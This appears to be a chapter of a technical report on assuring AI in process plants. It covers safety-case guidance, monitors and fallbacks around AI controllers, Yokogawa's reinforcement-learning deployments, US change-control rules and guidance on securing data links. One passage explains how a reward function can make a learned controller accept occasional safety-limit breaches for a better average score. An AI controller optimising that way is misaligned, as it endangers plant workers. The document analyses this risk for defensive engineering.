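### Arguing the case without a standard

The IET's guidance is meant for companies that cannot wait for the specification. Its working group included former inspectors from HSE and Britain's nuclear regulator. The guidance is organised around ten subjects, called pillars, including hazard analysis, data, security, human factors and maintenance. Its order of preference, taken from TR 5469, is more useful in practice. A company should first apply existing standards to every part of the system that allows it. Where that fails, it should identify the principle behind the rule and show that it has met it another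 way. If it can't, it should restrict the AI to work that does not affect safety.

Engineers must be able to trace each piece of software back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. A developer could instead trace each group of training data to a hazard in the HAZOP and show that every hazard has enough data behind it. Whether this is equivalent is a matter of judgement, but an assessor can at least see and challenge the argument.

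The IET also warns about removing outliers when preparing data. Developers often do this because outliers make a model less accurate on average. In a process plant, an outlier may be a faulty reading or one of the few records of a real upset. Deleting a record of a real upset can improve the model's test score while removing the case that the safety function exists for. Someone who knows the process therefore has to help clean the data.

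DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) goes further into how to organise the evidence. It is a framework for setting requirements case by case and showing throughout a system's life that it meets them. A company using it starts with a claim, such as "the controller will not raise the pressure above 18 bar", and links the claim to test results, reasoning and assumptions. If one assumption is that the feedstock stays the same and the feedstock then changes, the company can see which claim is no longer supported.

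In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, DNV research scientist Hafver (2025) describes how the framework divides this work among companies. Each company produces an assurance module for its own part, and an "assurance contract" keeps the modules consistent. For example, a supplier may have shown that its model is accurate between 5 and 15 bar, while the operating company needs it to work up to 20 bar. Comparing the two modules reveals the gap before the model is used at the plant. On Askepott, KCA Deutag relied on a supplier's analysis that it could not obtain, and this method would have required someone to produce it.

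DNV (2026) argued that approving an AI system once is not enough and that companies need to monitor the system, update the evidence and reassess the risks throughout its life. DNV sells assurance and would benefit if it became continuous, but the argument is right for any model that a company retrains or whose surroundings change.

The recommended practice helps a company derive requirements but provides no general pass mark. It also excludes the management systems and work processes of the organisations involved. Many of the faults Havtil found were in those systems and processes, such as cancelled studies and findings closed only on paper. A company could follow the framework carefully and still need a separate check on whether its people act on the results.

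### Keeping AI out or putting a limit around it

Some engineers would keep learned models out of safety functions altogether. Markussen and colleagues come close to this view for the petroleum industry because they see little that AI could add to safety functions there. Testing is another reason to exclude these models, since each needs hundreds or thousands of representative tests, and retraining puts the results in doubt.

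The safety system is also the last protection when everything else has failed, so Norway requires it to work independently. If learned models ran both the control and the shutdown of the vessel, one gap in their shared training data could cause every layer to fail. The company could then not count any of the layers as protection, and the estimated rupture frequency would rise to once every ten years, the same as the frequency of the upset.

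People already trust their lives to complex software that has to work continuously in cars and aircraft, but Markussen and colleagues point out that suppliers in those industries develop the whole control function to a high level of integrity and run it on certified hardware and operating systems. These suppliers can often spread the cost over many identical units. Few Norwegian companies have done such work, and the cost of a system built for one platform is spread over far fewer copies.

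The alternative is to allow AI but constrain it with a conventional monitor or limit. Supporters of this approach can point to dangers that no simple sensor measures well. The IET sees a case for AI where it can detect previously undetectable threats, or where human decisions are prone to error. Excluding AI leaves those hazards with their existing protection, which may depend on one tired person. The AI's occasional mistakes become tolerable if conventional equipment can stop it from doing anything dangerous.

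TR 5469 describes three ways to build this protection:

- A monitor watches the AI and switches to a simpler conventional controller, or turns the equipment off, when it detects trouble.
- A supervisor restricts the AI's output to a range that engineers have shown to be safe.
- Several models vote on the answer, which helps only if they differ enough in their data, sensors and design to avoid making the same mistake.

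A limit on the output is hard to set. Suppose the vessel must stay below 20 bar, but hot metal and trapped water keep boiling the propane for four minutes after the valve closes, adding half a bar each minute. If the monitor acts at 19 bar, the pressure will still reach 21. It has to act before the pressure reaches 18 bar, and earlier if the pressure could rise faster. But if engineers set the limit very low for safety, it will restrict the AI most of the time, and the company will gain little from installing it.

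The choice between the two positions depends on whether the monitor can recognise every dangerous output in time. If it can, the company credits the risk reduction to the monitor alone, and the AI needs no SIL. This is a sound way to use AI for control, and at least one AI controller already runs in a process plant with a separate safety system behind it. But in practice it keeps AI out of the safety function, as the first group wanted.

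A monitor that cannot detect every dangerous output gives much less protection than it appears to. A conventional limit can stop a model from opening a valve too far, but it cannot detect that a model has missed the early signs of a kick unless another instrument also picks them up. Without such an instrument, the company must prove that the model itself is safe, and neither testing nor the available guidance yet gives it a dependable way to do so. A company has no reason to attempt this for a vessel with a good pressure sensor.

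### AI that only adds detection

A more promising use is to let AI trigger a protective action but not prevent one. The conventional trip still closes the hot-water valve at its fixed limit, even if the AI misses an upset. The AI can request the same action earlier, or in response to conditions the pressure sensor cannot detect, but it cannot delay, block or reset the trip.

TR 5469 puts AI at level C when it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The company can benefit from the AI without counting that benefit in its risk calculation. Suppose the conventional trip fails once in 100 demands and the AI would catch four out of five of the upsets that the trip missed. The real failure probability would be 1 in 500, but the company would still enter 1 in 100 because it has no solid evidence of how many upsets the AI would catch.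 A mistake about the AI's accuracy would therefore not affect the official estimate.

False alarms are the main problem. A detector that checks the vessel once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it is wrong in 1% of checks on a healthy vessel, it raises more than 5,000 false alarms a year, or about 14 a day, compared with one real upset in ten years. Even at one error in a million checks, it would raise about five false alarms for every real upset. If each false alarm shuts down the plant, staff have to restart it, which carries its own risks, and if the detector only sounds an alarm, staff will learn to ignore it.

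That habit can spread to the alarms the company does count. If staff miss 1 in 5 of them instead of 1 in 10, the estimated rupture rate doubles from one in 100,000 years to one in 50,000. It is just as harmful if staff trust the AI and stop checking the gauges themselves, as students did in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. A trial should therefore measure how staff respond to the existing alarms, with and without the AI, as well as how many upsets the AI finds.

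The company must also leave the existing protection alone. If the AI misses no upsets for a few years, a manager may propose testing the valve less often or removing a sensor that seems redundant. The plant would then depend on the AI for part of its protection, though nobody had qualified it for that role. Under management of change, the company should treat such a proposal as a change to the safety function, even if nobody has altered the AI.

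## AI controllers in process plants

AI can control part of a plant without being part of its safety function. In January 2022, a learned controller took over two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, and it now controls them in routine production. Its supplier, the automation company Yokogawa, has since installed a larger system at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Almost all public information about the two installations comes from Yokogawa and its customers, who have released results but very little of the underlying data.

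### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Control-room staff had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level while heating it with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. These aims can conflict, and sudden rain or snow could disturb both.

Plants automate most jobs like this with PID control, which moves a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model to predict how the process will behave and adjust the targets. Yokogawa (2022) reported that neither method could handle this part of the column, so staff adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

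The AI controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while staff monitored it. The product met its specifications throughout. The plant then belonged to JSR, whose synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, the companies resumed the test and ran it for most of a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. They announced the controller's formal adoption in March 2023.

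Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. The article was produced with Yokogawa's support. Sakura's statement does not rule out problems with sensors, valves or the link to the control system.

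The companies reported a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. However, a footnote in Yokogawa (2023) gives the baseline as only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a fifth of all the steam the column used, total steam use would fall by 8%. The companies did not give the quantities or explain how they allowed for differences in weather and feedstock.

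### How the controller learns

The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated process-control problems, describes the basic loop. The controller reads the state of the process, such as levels, temperatures and flows, and chooses an action, such as a valve setting. The process then moves to a new state and the controller receives a reward. Training adjusts the controller's policy, the rule that links states to actions, to maximize the expected total reward, because a valve movement can affect the column long afterwards.

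Trial and error on a live column would be dangerous, so the controller learned in a simulator. Yokogawa's engineers built the simulator from the plant's design information, and Sakura said they also used operating data. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the learning algorithm, FKDPP, in 2018 and tried it on a set of water tanks in 2019 and a simulated chemical plant in 2020. The simulator is itself a model, and the controller learns any errors in it, although Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes FKDPP as working "without predefined models".

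Most of the computing for a reinforcement learning controller happens during training. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) lists this as an advantage over methods that solve an optimisation problem while the plant runs. Training the controller in advance also helps with approval, because engineers can test the finished policy before connecting it to a valve.

Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on FKDPP, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. Suppose the controller loses one point for each percentage point by which the level misses its target, and two points for each tonne of steam. It loses six points if it holds the level on target with three tonnes, but only five if it lets the level sit four percentage points low with half a tonne, so training will favour the lower level.

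That trade may be sensible for energy, but it is dangerous for a rare hazard. Suppose the penalty for breaking a safety limit is 100 points, and one way of running the column breaks it once in 1,000 runs. The average penalty is 0.1 points per run. If avoiding the hazard requires extra steam that lowers the score by 0.2 points every run, the policy that occasionally breaks the limit has the better average score. Engineers can raise the penalty, but this has no effect unless the simulator produces the hazard.

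Enforcing limits that a controller must never break remains a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). ENEOS Materials put rule-based limits around its controller rather than relying on the reward to enforce them.

### From the simulator to continuous use

The project took 18 months from its start in August 2020 to the end of the 35-day trial. The companies gave the AI more control in stages.

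| Stage | Evidence the companies describe | What they have not published |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a simulator | The model learned to control a simulated column | How closely the simulator matched the real column, and which faults it included |
| Engineering review | Stable behaviour on past and live data, acceptable actions during past problems, a clear energy benefit | Pass marks, and how many past problems they checked |
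| Six months of manual entry | Staff reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in those they accepted | How many they rejected, and why |
| 35 days of direct control | Product within specification, no manual takeover | Alarms, and how often the AI reached its limits |
| Most of a year of direct control, then adoption | Stable running in all seasons and after plant modifications | Criteria for adoption, and what the modifications were |

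During the review, engineers sent the model back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, so a model with an excellent score could still fail.

Past data can show only part of how a model would perform. If the records contain a sudden rise in a column's level, engineers can see which valve setting the model would have chosen, but not how the column would have responded, because the later readings depend on what the staff did at the time.

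The six months of manual entry probably produced the best safety evidence. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, the AI would have made about 17,500 recommendations. If staff rejected 1% of them, the company would have about 175 cases in which an experienced person thought the AI was wrong. But rejected settings were never applied, so the company could not learn from this stage how the AI would recover from its own mistakes.

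Some suppliers sell AI that only recommends actions and leaves the decision to staff, such as the agents Emerson (2026) launched for power and water plants. Staff approval makes sense for diagnosing a stalled turbine start-up, which happens occasionally. When an adjustment is needed every 15 minutes, staff can easily start approving it out of habit, and keeping the approval step would have given staff at ENEOS Materials little relief.

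Neither company has named the person or committee who approved each stage. Yokogawa has published only how the two companies divided the work. JSR chose the problem, assessed the controller's safety and validity, and considered which safety systems a real plant would need. Yokogawa built and maintained the AI. JSR, as the plant's owner, therefore judged its supplier's product, which KCA Deutag could not properly do on Askepott without the supplier's analysis. It is unclear who at JSR could have stopped the project, or whether that person was independent of the team running it. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the work under an industrial safety programme, but the companies do not mention a review by a safety regulator.

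Despite these gaps, the companies rightly collected evidence before giving the AI direct control, whereas Equinor wrote Novos into its rig contracts before the factory test.

### Limits, fallback and shutdown

ENEOS Materials has not published its rule-based limits, but such limits usually restrict how far or how fast a valve may move. If the model outputs a valve opening of 80% and the limit is 70%, the control system sends 70%. This blocks extreme outputs but not a persistent error within the permitted range. If a permitted setting lowers the liquid level in the column by one percentage point a minute, the level will fall from 50% to 10% in 40 minutes. The company therefore also needs a limit on the level itself, or an alarm that gives staff time to step in.

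Staff can stop the AI and return to conventional operation. At many plants that would mean switching back to a PID controller, but in Yokkaichi the AI replaced manual work, so someone would have to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. That pace is slow enough for a person to take over if they still know how. When ENEOS Materials adopted the AI, Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology there, named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's difficulties. After more than four years, some people on shift may never have run the column by hand. Regular manual shifts or simulator practice would maintain the skill, but the company has not said whether it does either.

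Staff also have to know when to stop the AI. The companies planned their response to AI malfunctions before the trial but have not described it. A computer that stops responding is much easier to detect than a wrong but plausible valve setting.

According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions are met. For example, it can keep a pump from starting while a valve is closed. The control system also works alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire and gas systems.

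This principle is right, but the protection it gives depends on the wiring. CENTUM, the control system that carries out the AI's commands, also runs some interlocks, and a company can't rely on those if CENTUM has a fault. The companies have not published which of the column's hazards the separate emergency shutdown system covers, or whether that system shares a level sensor with the AI.

### What four years of running can prove

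The controller has handled hot and cold weather, daily changes in feedstock, maintenance shutdowns and at least one set of plant modifications. This is strong evidence that it can do its normal job. The 35-day trial alone was weaker evidence because it covered only winter.

Four years of operation is weak evidence about rare hazardous states. If the column has a serious upset once every ten years on average, the chance that it had none in four years is about two in three. The controller may also not have learned about some dangers. For example, butadiene can form a solid polymer that grows inside pipework until the metal ruptures, and a simulator built to teach level control might well leave that out. Yokogawa itself claims only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

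The developers argue that the AI doesn't have to handle such states well, because limits restrict what it can do, staff can switch it off, and separate equipment shuts the plant down. This argument is convincing if that equipment really is independent and covers the column's hazards. The same protection was in place when people set the valves, and people make mistakes too. If staff made one serious error in 10,000 adjustments, they would make three or four a year, and the AI may well make fewer.

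AI control could also make the safety system act more often, if saving steam means running the column closer to a limit. The companies could test this by comparing the number of alarms, interlock actions and shutdowns under manual and AI control in similar weather. They probably have the records, and the comparison would be better evidence about safety than the steam savings are.

### Several agents at a gas plant

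In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This kind of unit uses a liquid called amine to wash carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Steam then heats the amine to drive off these gases so that the plant can reuse the amine.

Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's CENTUM system to use its existing safety functions. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, until they controlled the unit's core process. Engineer Live adds, without citing a source, that engineers tested how the agents responded to disturbances and behaved near their limits, and that the plant's interlocks remained intact.

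Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%, with a steadier process and much less manual work. These results were preliminary, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Thirteen months later, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), written by a French news service's AI agents, still gave the same figures. The announcement did not include the measurement period, the baseline or the amount of hydrogen sulphide left in the treated gas. The hydrogen sulphide figure matters most for safety, because it is easy to use less amine and steam if the gas is allowed to come out dirtier.

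Several agents can make changes that are harmless alone but hazardous together, a risk that hardly arises with Yokkaichi's two valves. For example, if one agent slightly reduces the flow of amine while another reduces the steam that regenerates it, more hydrogen sulphide could get through. Yokogawa describes the agents as coordinated but doesn't explain how. Engineers would need to test them together, including when one stops and the others keep running.

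There is also much less public information about the approval of the Saudi installation than about Yokkaichi's, even though the Saudi installation covers a larger and more hazardous process and so needed more evidence. Aramco and Yokogawa have not said how long each phase lasted, whether staff first entered the AI's settings by hand, what limits apply, or who decided to move from one phase to the next.

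### AI control as a standard function

The main step in 2026 was to make the technology easier to buy. In November Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM with built-in AI functions, announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The potential market is large because Yokogawa has delivered more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but plants that buy the new version may not let the AI control anything.

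According to Le Fil IA, the AI now runs as a block inside the field control station, the computer that also runs the plant's ordinary control loops. Staff monitor it on their usual screens, much like a PID controller, which avoids the two sets of displays that troubled the drillers on Askepott. But if the station fails, both the AI and its conventional fallback could stop at once.

The new version can also estimate product quality or a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows, and it displays how much each reading contributed. This could help staff question a strange result. But if a plant uses the estimate to guide the AI and also shows it to the staff who supervise the AI, one faulty thermometer could mislead both.

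The company that runs the plant evaluates the trained model before using it. In Yokkaichi, the developers worked with the plant's engineers on a single column for 18 months. A company that receives AI control in a routine software upgrade would still need a realistic simulator, a long period of manual entry and a check of every interlock. The upgrade includes none of these, and the company may be tempted to treat it as a minor change, as Equinor treated Novos.

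## American change-control rules and guidance on AI in control systems

The main American rules for chemical plants, offshore platforms and pipelines rely more on companies reviewing each change before they make it, whereas Norway requires companies to qualify new technology before using it. None of these American rules mentions AI, so a chemical plant that bought Yokogawa's new CENTUM version would have to decide whether switching on the AI counted as a change. Reviewing each change works well for equipment such as a new valve, but less well for a model that changes every month.

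### Three sets of binding rules

The process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, covers plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets out what a company must consider before changing chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. This includes the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The company must also train affected staff before they start up the changed process. Williams began its review of the new valves at Geismar after they were already in use.

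The standard excludes oil and gas well drilling, as well as remote sites that employees visit only periodically. The second exclusion could matter more as automation improves. If a company used AI to run an isolated plant without permanent staff, the standard might no longer cover the plant, even though its operation would now depend on the AI.

The eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* sets separate rules for drilling in federal waters. They require a similar review before any change, including changes in personnel. If a company cuts a crew because an AI system now does part of the work, it has to review the smaller crew as well as the software. Managers must also name the people responsible for the safety management system and review that system at least once a year.

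America's nearest equivalent to Norwegian qualification is an offshore rule on "new or unusual technology". According to Safety+Health's *Offshore safety agency final rule bolsters approval process*, the rule covers the review and approval of projects that use equipment or procedures in conditions where nobody has used them before. Its scope includes equipment for high pressures and temperatures. A company planning to put a learned model in charge of drilling should ask the regulator early whether the rule applies.

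Pipeline rules focus on control room staff, whom the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates. These staff use a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings from distant sites and can send commands back. PHMSA's *FAQs Control Room Management* (2018) explains that its rules apply wherever staff remotely monitor and control pipeline equipment, including pumps, compressors and tanks. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), published when the rules were new, describes staff who watch for abnormal conditions and respond by operating the equipment themselves or alerting someone else.

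Several duties in the rule for oil and other hazardous liquids, the eCFR's *Control room management*, would be useful for AI:

- Every month the company must identify safety-related points that have produced false alarms, had their alarms inhibited or been stuck on manual values for too long. A poor leak-detection model should show up here.
- Every year it must check that staff have enough time to analyse alarms and respond to them.
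- Every year it must also test the communication plan that staff would need to run the pipeline manually.

Other duties fit AI less well. The company must define the qualifications of anyone who can direct or override control-room staff, which makes sense for a supervisor but not for software that changes pump speeds by itself. It must also coordinate with control-room staff on any change that could affect the control room, but the detailed requirement concerns physical changes to the pipeline. The general duty covers retraining a leak detector, but a company following the detailed requirement could easily overlook it.

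### Few changes in 2025 and 2026

OSHA has long planned to update its standard, but in September 2025 it classed the work as a long-term action. The work kept that status in the next agenda, which means OSHA expects to take no new action on it for at least 12 months, according to the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*.

The Environmental Protection Agency has proposed to withdraw or weaken much of what it added to its own chemical accident rules in 2024. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), the agency could either abolish mandatory third-party audits or keep them mainly for plants with two reportable accidents in five years. Outside auditors are among the few independent people who might ask how a company approved its model updates, so either option would make it less likely that anyone independent asks.

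PHMSA issued 40 rule documents on 24 April 2026. *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings* (Hainline, Olenchuk and Kim, 2026) describes proposals including changes to valve inspections, reporting thresholds and the use of drones and satellites to patrol pipelines. As of August 2026, the wording of the control-room rule for liquids had not changed since 2017.

Offshore, the Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) made 23 more industry standards binding and updated 40 others. It also amended parts of the safety management requirements, but not the section on management of change. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), then the offshore safety regulator, had been planning to update the edition of the main industry document behind those requirements (BSEE, 2025).

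A month later, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order of 10 July 2026, merged BSEE with the bureau that leases offshore areas to companies. Existing regulations stay in force. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Democrats and environmentalists criticize the merger for reversing reforms that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The department answers that company failures were the main root causes of the disaster, and it has kept the office that collects oil revenue separate. The new agency's director has nine months to settle its structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement. Until then, a company with a novel question about AI may struggle to find someone who can answer it.

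### A furnace model that changes every month

A refinery furnace burns gas to heat oil flowing through steel tubes. With too little air, unburned fuel can collect and explode, and with too much fuel, the tubes can overheat and rupture. In a hypothetical refinery, a model recommends the furnace's fuel and air settings, control-room staff enter them by hand, and the supplier retrains the model each month on the latest plant data.

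OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind" from management of change, and defines it as a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". This is easy to apply to a pump, because the specification gives the flow, pressure and materials. For the furnace model, it depends on how detailed the company's specification is. If the specification requires only that the model recommend efficient settings, almost any new version would be exempt. If it also sets limits on the recommendations and lists difficult cases the model must handle, someone has to test each new version to know whether it qualifies, and that testing is already most of a review.

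The offshore rules give the example of a component with "the same performance capabilities". A retrained model fits this example even less well, because the supplier retrains it to change its performance.

A non-binding appendix to OSHA's standard lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model that determine what it recommends, so a supplier would have only a weak argument that retraining leaves the program unchanged.

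A better argument for the exemption is that staff change furnace settings all day without a review. The appendix accepts this as long as they stay within the established limits, so a new model that recommends only permitted settings arguably changes nothing that matters. But companies often set limits for each variable separately, and a combination of permitted settings can leave the furnace short of air. Suppose the furnace normally gets 15% more air than the fuel needs, and staff may raise the fuel by 20% or cut the air by 10%. Doing both would supply only 1.15 × 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.86 of the air required. An experienced person would not choose that combination, and the version of the model that the company reviewed may never have recommended it, but a later version might.

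The company should therefore treat each retrained version as a change. It still has to decide how much review each version needs, and the appendix allows some discretion. A checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough when the effect is "minor and well understood", while a complex change may need a hazard study and approval from several departments.

| Design | Main cost | What it can miss |
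|---|---|---|
| Review every update in full | Staff time, and delay before each update | Slow change over many updates; reviewers who stop looking closely |
| Approve a bounded update procedure in advance | Building and maintaining good tests | Hazards outside the tests; plant changes that make the bounds wrong |
| Freeze the model | Falling accuracy, and monitoring to detect it | Changes in the plant that nobody connects to the model |

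If five people spend half a day fully reviewing each monthly update, one model takes 30 working days a year. Twenty models would take 600 days, or nearly three people's full-time work. The reviewers would also approve most versions without finding a problem, which is poor training for spotting a dangerous one. And if they compare each version only with the previous one, they can miss a steady trend. Lowering the recommended oxygen level of the exhaust gas by 0.2 percentage points a month looks harmless, but after a year the level has gone from 3% to 0.6%, leaving very little spare air.

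Under a bounded procedure, the company thoroughly reviews the update process once. The procedure might require the supplier to use only data from recently calibrated sensors and to test each version on several hundred stored cases, including failed burners and a faulty oxygen reading. Recommendations for normal conditions would have to stay close to those of the version the company originally reviewed, so that successive updates could not gradually reduce the air too far. A named engineer would sign a checklist each month and keep the old version ready for use. The approval would lapse after a year, or as soon as the company changed the fuel, burners, sensors or what the model is used for.

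OSHA's standard does not provide for approving a series of changes in advance. It requires the company to consider the safety effects "prior to any change", so the company would have to argue that it had considered them for the whole series. Recording each update as a separate change with its own short checklist would strengthen that argument. The argument could still fail because the tests cover only the stored cases, which may not be enough to call the effect of retraining "well understood".

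Freezing the model avoids these questions and keeps the test results valid for longer, but the furnace will keep changing. Burners foul and the refinery buys different crude oil, so a model that was accurate in January may recommend too little air by October. Because there is no new version to review, nothing prompts staff to check the model. A frozen model therefore needs a limit on how far its predictions may differ from the measurements before staff stop using it.

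The bounded procedure is the best choice for this furnace, provided a separate safety system cuts off the fuel when the air or flame is inadequate. The procedure gives people a regular reason to check the model and reserves full review for updates that fail a test. Without that safety system, the company should freeze the model and review any replacement in full.

### The allied guidance of December 2025

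On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other cybersecurity and intelligence agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on AI in control systems. Two of the other agencies were American, and the rest were from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. BP and several security companies contributed.

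The agencies set out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks and how people develop it securely, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether AI suits the particular job, and deal with the risks from data, suppliers and older equipment.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and audits.
4. Build in oversight and a way to fail safely.

The second principle includes asking whether established technology would do the job. In its summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) states more bluntly that companies should use AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

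To show where AI is likely to appear, the agencies use the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into layers.

| Level | What it contains | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | None of its own; supplies data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control systems and screens for one process | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble |
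| 3 | Site-wide systems and stored plant data | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models, AI agents and analysis of exported data |

The furnace model would usually be at level 3. The table describes common practice and does not forbid anything, but it is useful for judging how close each kind of AI is to the equipment. It is less useful for judging danger, since even a language model on the business network can affect safety if it helps plan maintenance.

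The agencies are unusually firm about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible but false information. This clearly rules out a chatbot that decides whether to shut down the furnace, but it is less clear about one that summarises the emergency procedure for a person who then decides. If the summary leaves out a step, the person may make the wrong decision without knowing that the model contributed to it.

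CISA and its partners recommend monitoring the results for drift and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. They also advise companies to keep refining models with new data and to validate them in simulation first. That is sensible, but every refinement raises the furnace question again. The agencies leave each company to fit continuous updating into its own change procedures.

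The guidance on contracts addresses a problem Havtil found in Norway, where some suppliers changed products without telling the buyer. A company should require its suppliers to disclose any AI in a product, list its software components and say where the model runs. Suppliers should also report signs that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action. The buyer should be able to switch AI features off and should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. A large refinery can probably get most of these terms, but a small plant buying a standard product may have to accept what the supplier offers.

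The agencies hold that people remain responsible for safety. They want companies to limit AI that controls equipment without a person in the loop, since trouble can escalate before anyone notices. They would be cautious about a system like the Yokkaichi controller, which moves two valves without approval, but they do not rule it out. They also want staff to be able to check the AI against another source, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, which for the furnace might mean looking at the flame.

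If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. The company should write down how to bypass the AI and add the AI's possible failures to existing safety and emergency procedures. The agencies also list the loss of manual skills as a risk.

The advice is less detailed about numerical safety requirements. In a worked example, a company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but the safety requirement is only that false alarms be "rare". The example mentions only one risk, replacing equipment too early, and sets no limit on how many failures the model may miss.

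### When the data link leads back into the plant

Many suppliers run their models on their own computers or in the cloud, so plant data have to leave the site. In a careless design, the supplier's computer logs in to a database inside the plant whenever it needs new readings, so the plant must keep a connection open to the outside. An attacker who breaks into the supplier's computer can use that connection to enter the plant network, and may go on from the database to the equipment that controls the furnace.

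Read-only access reduces this risk because the supplier's account can read the furnace temperature but cannot change the fuel valve. However, software enforces this restriction, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the database server may get around it.

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant network. A computer inside the plant sends selected readings to an intermediate server, where the supplier collects them. For stronger protection, the company can use a one-way link. One common type has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can travel back, whatever software an attacker controls.

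A one-way link suits a model that only monitors equipment for an outside maintenance team. It is harder to use with the furnace model, whose recommendations have to get back to the control room. Staff could read them on a separate screen and type in the settings, as they did during the six months of manual entry in Yokkaichi. No command then crosses the network, but an attacker who tampers with the model can still affect the furnace by misleading staff into entering a bad setting. Limits on the settings, staff who can question them and a separate safety system protect against this, as they do against ordinary model errors.

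The company could instead run the model inside the plant. It would no longer need a live link to the supplier, but each monthly retraining would bring a new file into the plant. Someone would have to confirm that each file came from the supplier unaltered and test it on an isolated computer before installing it. This is another reason to have a fixed update procedure, since one monthly check can cover both security and process safety.

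Companies also need to protect the data they send out. The agencies say that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety logic stay valuable to an attacker for years. Sending all of this to a supplier to improve a model creates a good target for anyone planning an attack on the plant. The furnace model needs only temperatures, flows and oxygen readings, so the company has no reason to send the shutdown logic.

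### How advice can become a duty

The American rules are binding, so a company must review any change covered by OSHA's standard. The allied guidance, including its advice on one-way links, is voluntary and carries no penalties.

Many binding American requirements began as voluntary industry documents. The offshore safety management rules, for example, are built around a "recommended practice" from the American Petroleum Institute, which became compulsory when the government incorporated it into the regulations. The government could do the same with a future AI standard. The drawback for fast-moving technology is that incorporation applies to a specific edition, and according to BSEE, companies must keep complying with that edition even after the industry body replaces it.

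Inspectors have a less direct way to enforce the guidance. OSHA requires companies to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and the offshore rules refer to "generally accepted practice". If most refineries came to use one-way links for AI, an inspector could argue that a refinery with an open connection did not meet that standard. The guidance alone would be weak support because it is new, broad and written by security agencies. The inspector would need to show that the industry had accepted the practice.

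Pipeline companies must follow their own written control-room procedures, so a company that copied the agencies' advice into those procedures might also be held responsible for not following it. Hainline and colleagues report that in April 2026 PHMSA took a narrower view of some separate guidance on pipeline integrity, saying that a company must follow its procedures but that including parts of the guidance in them does not make those parts enforceable. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to commit to less in its written procedures, which would be unfortunate if the company also did less as a result.

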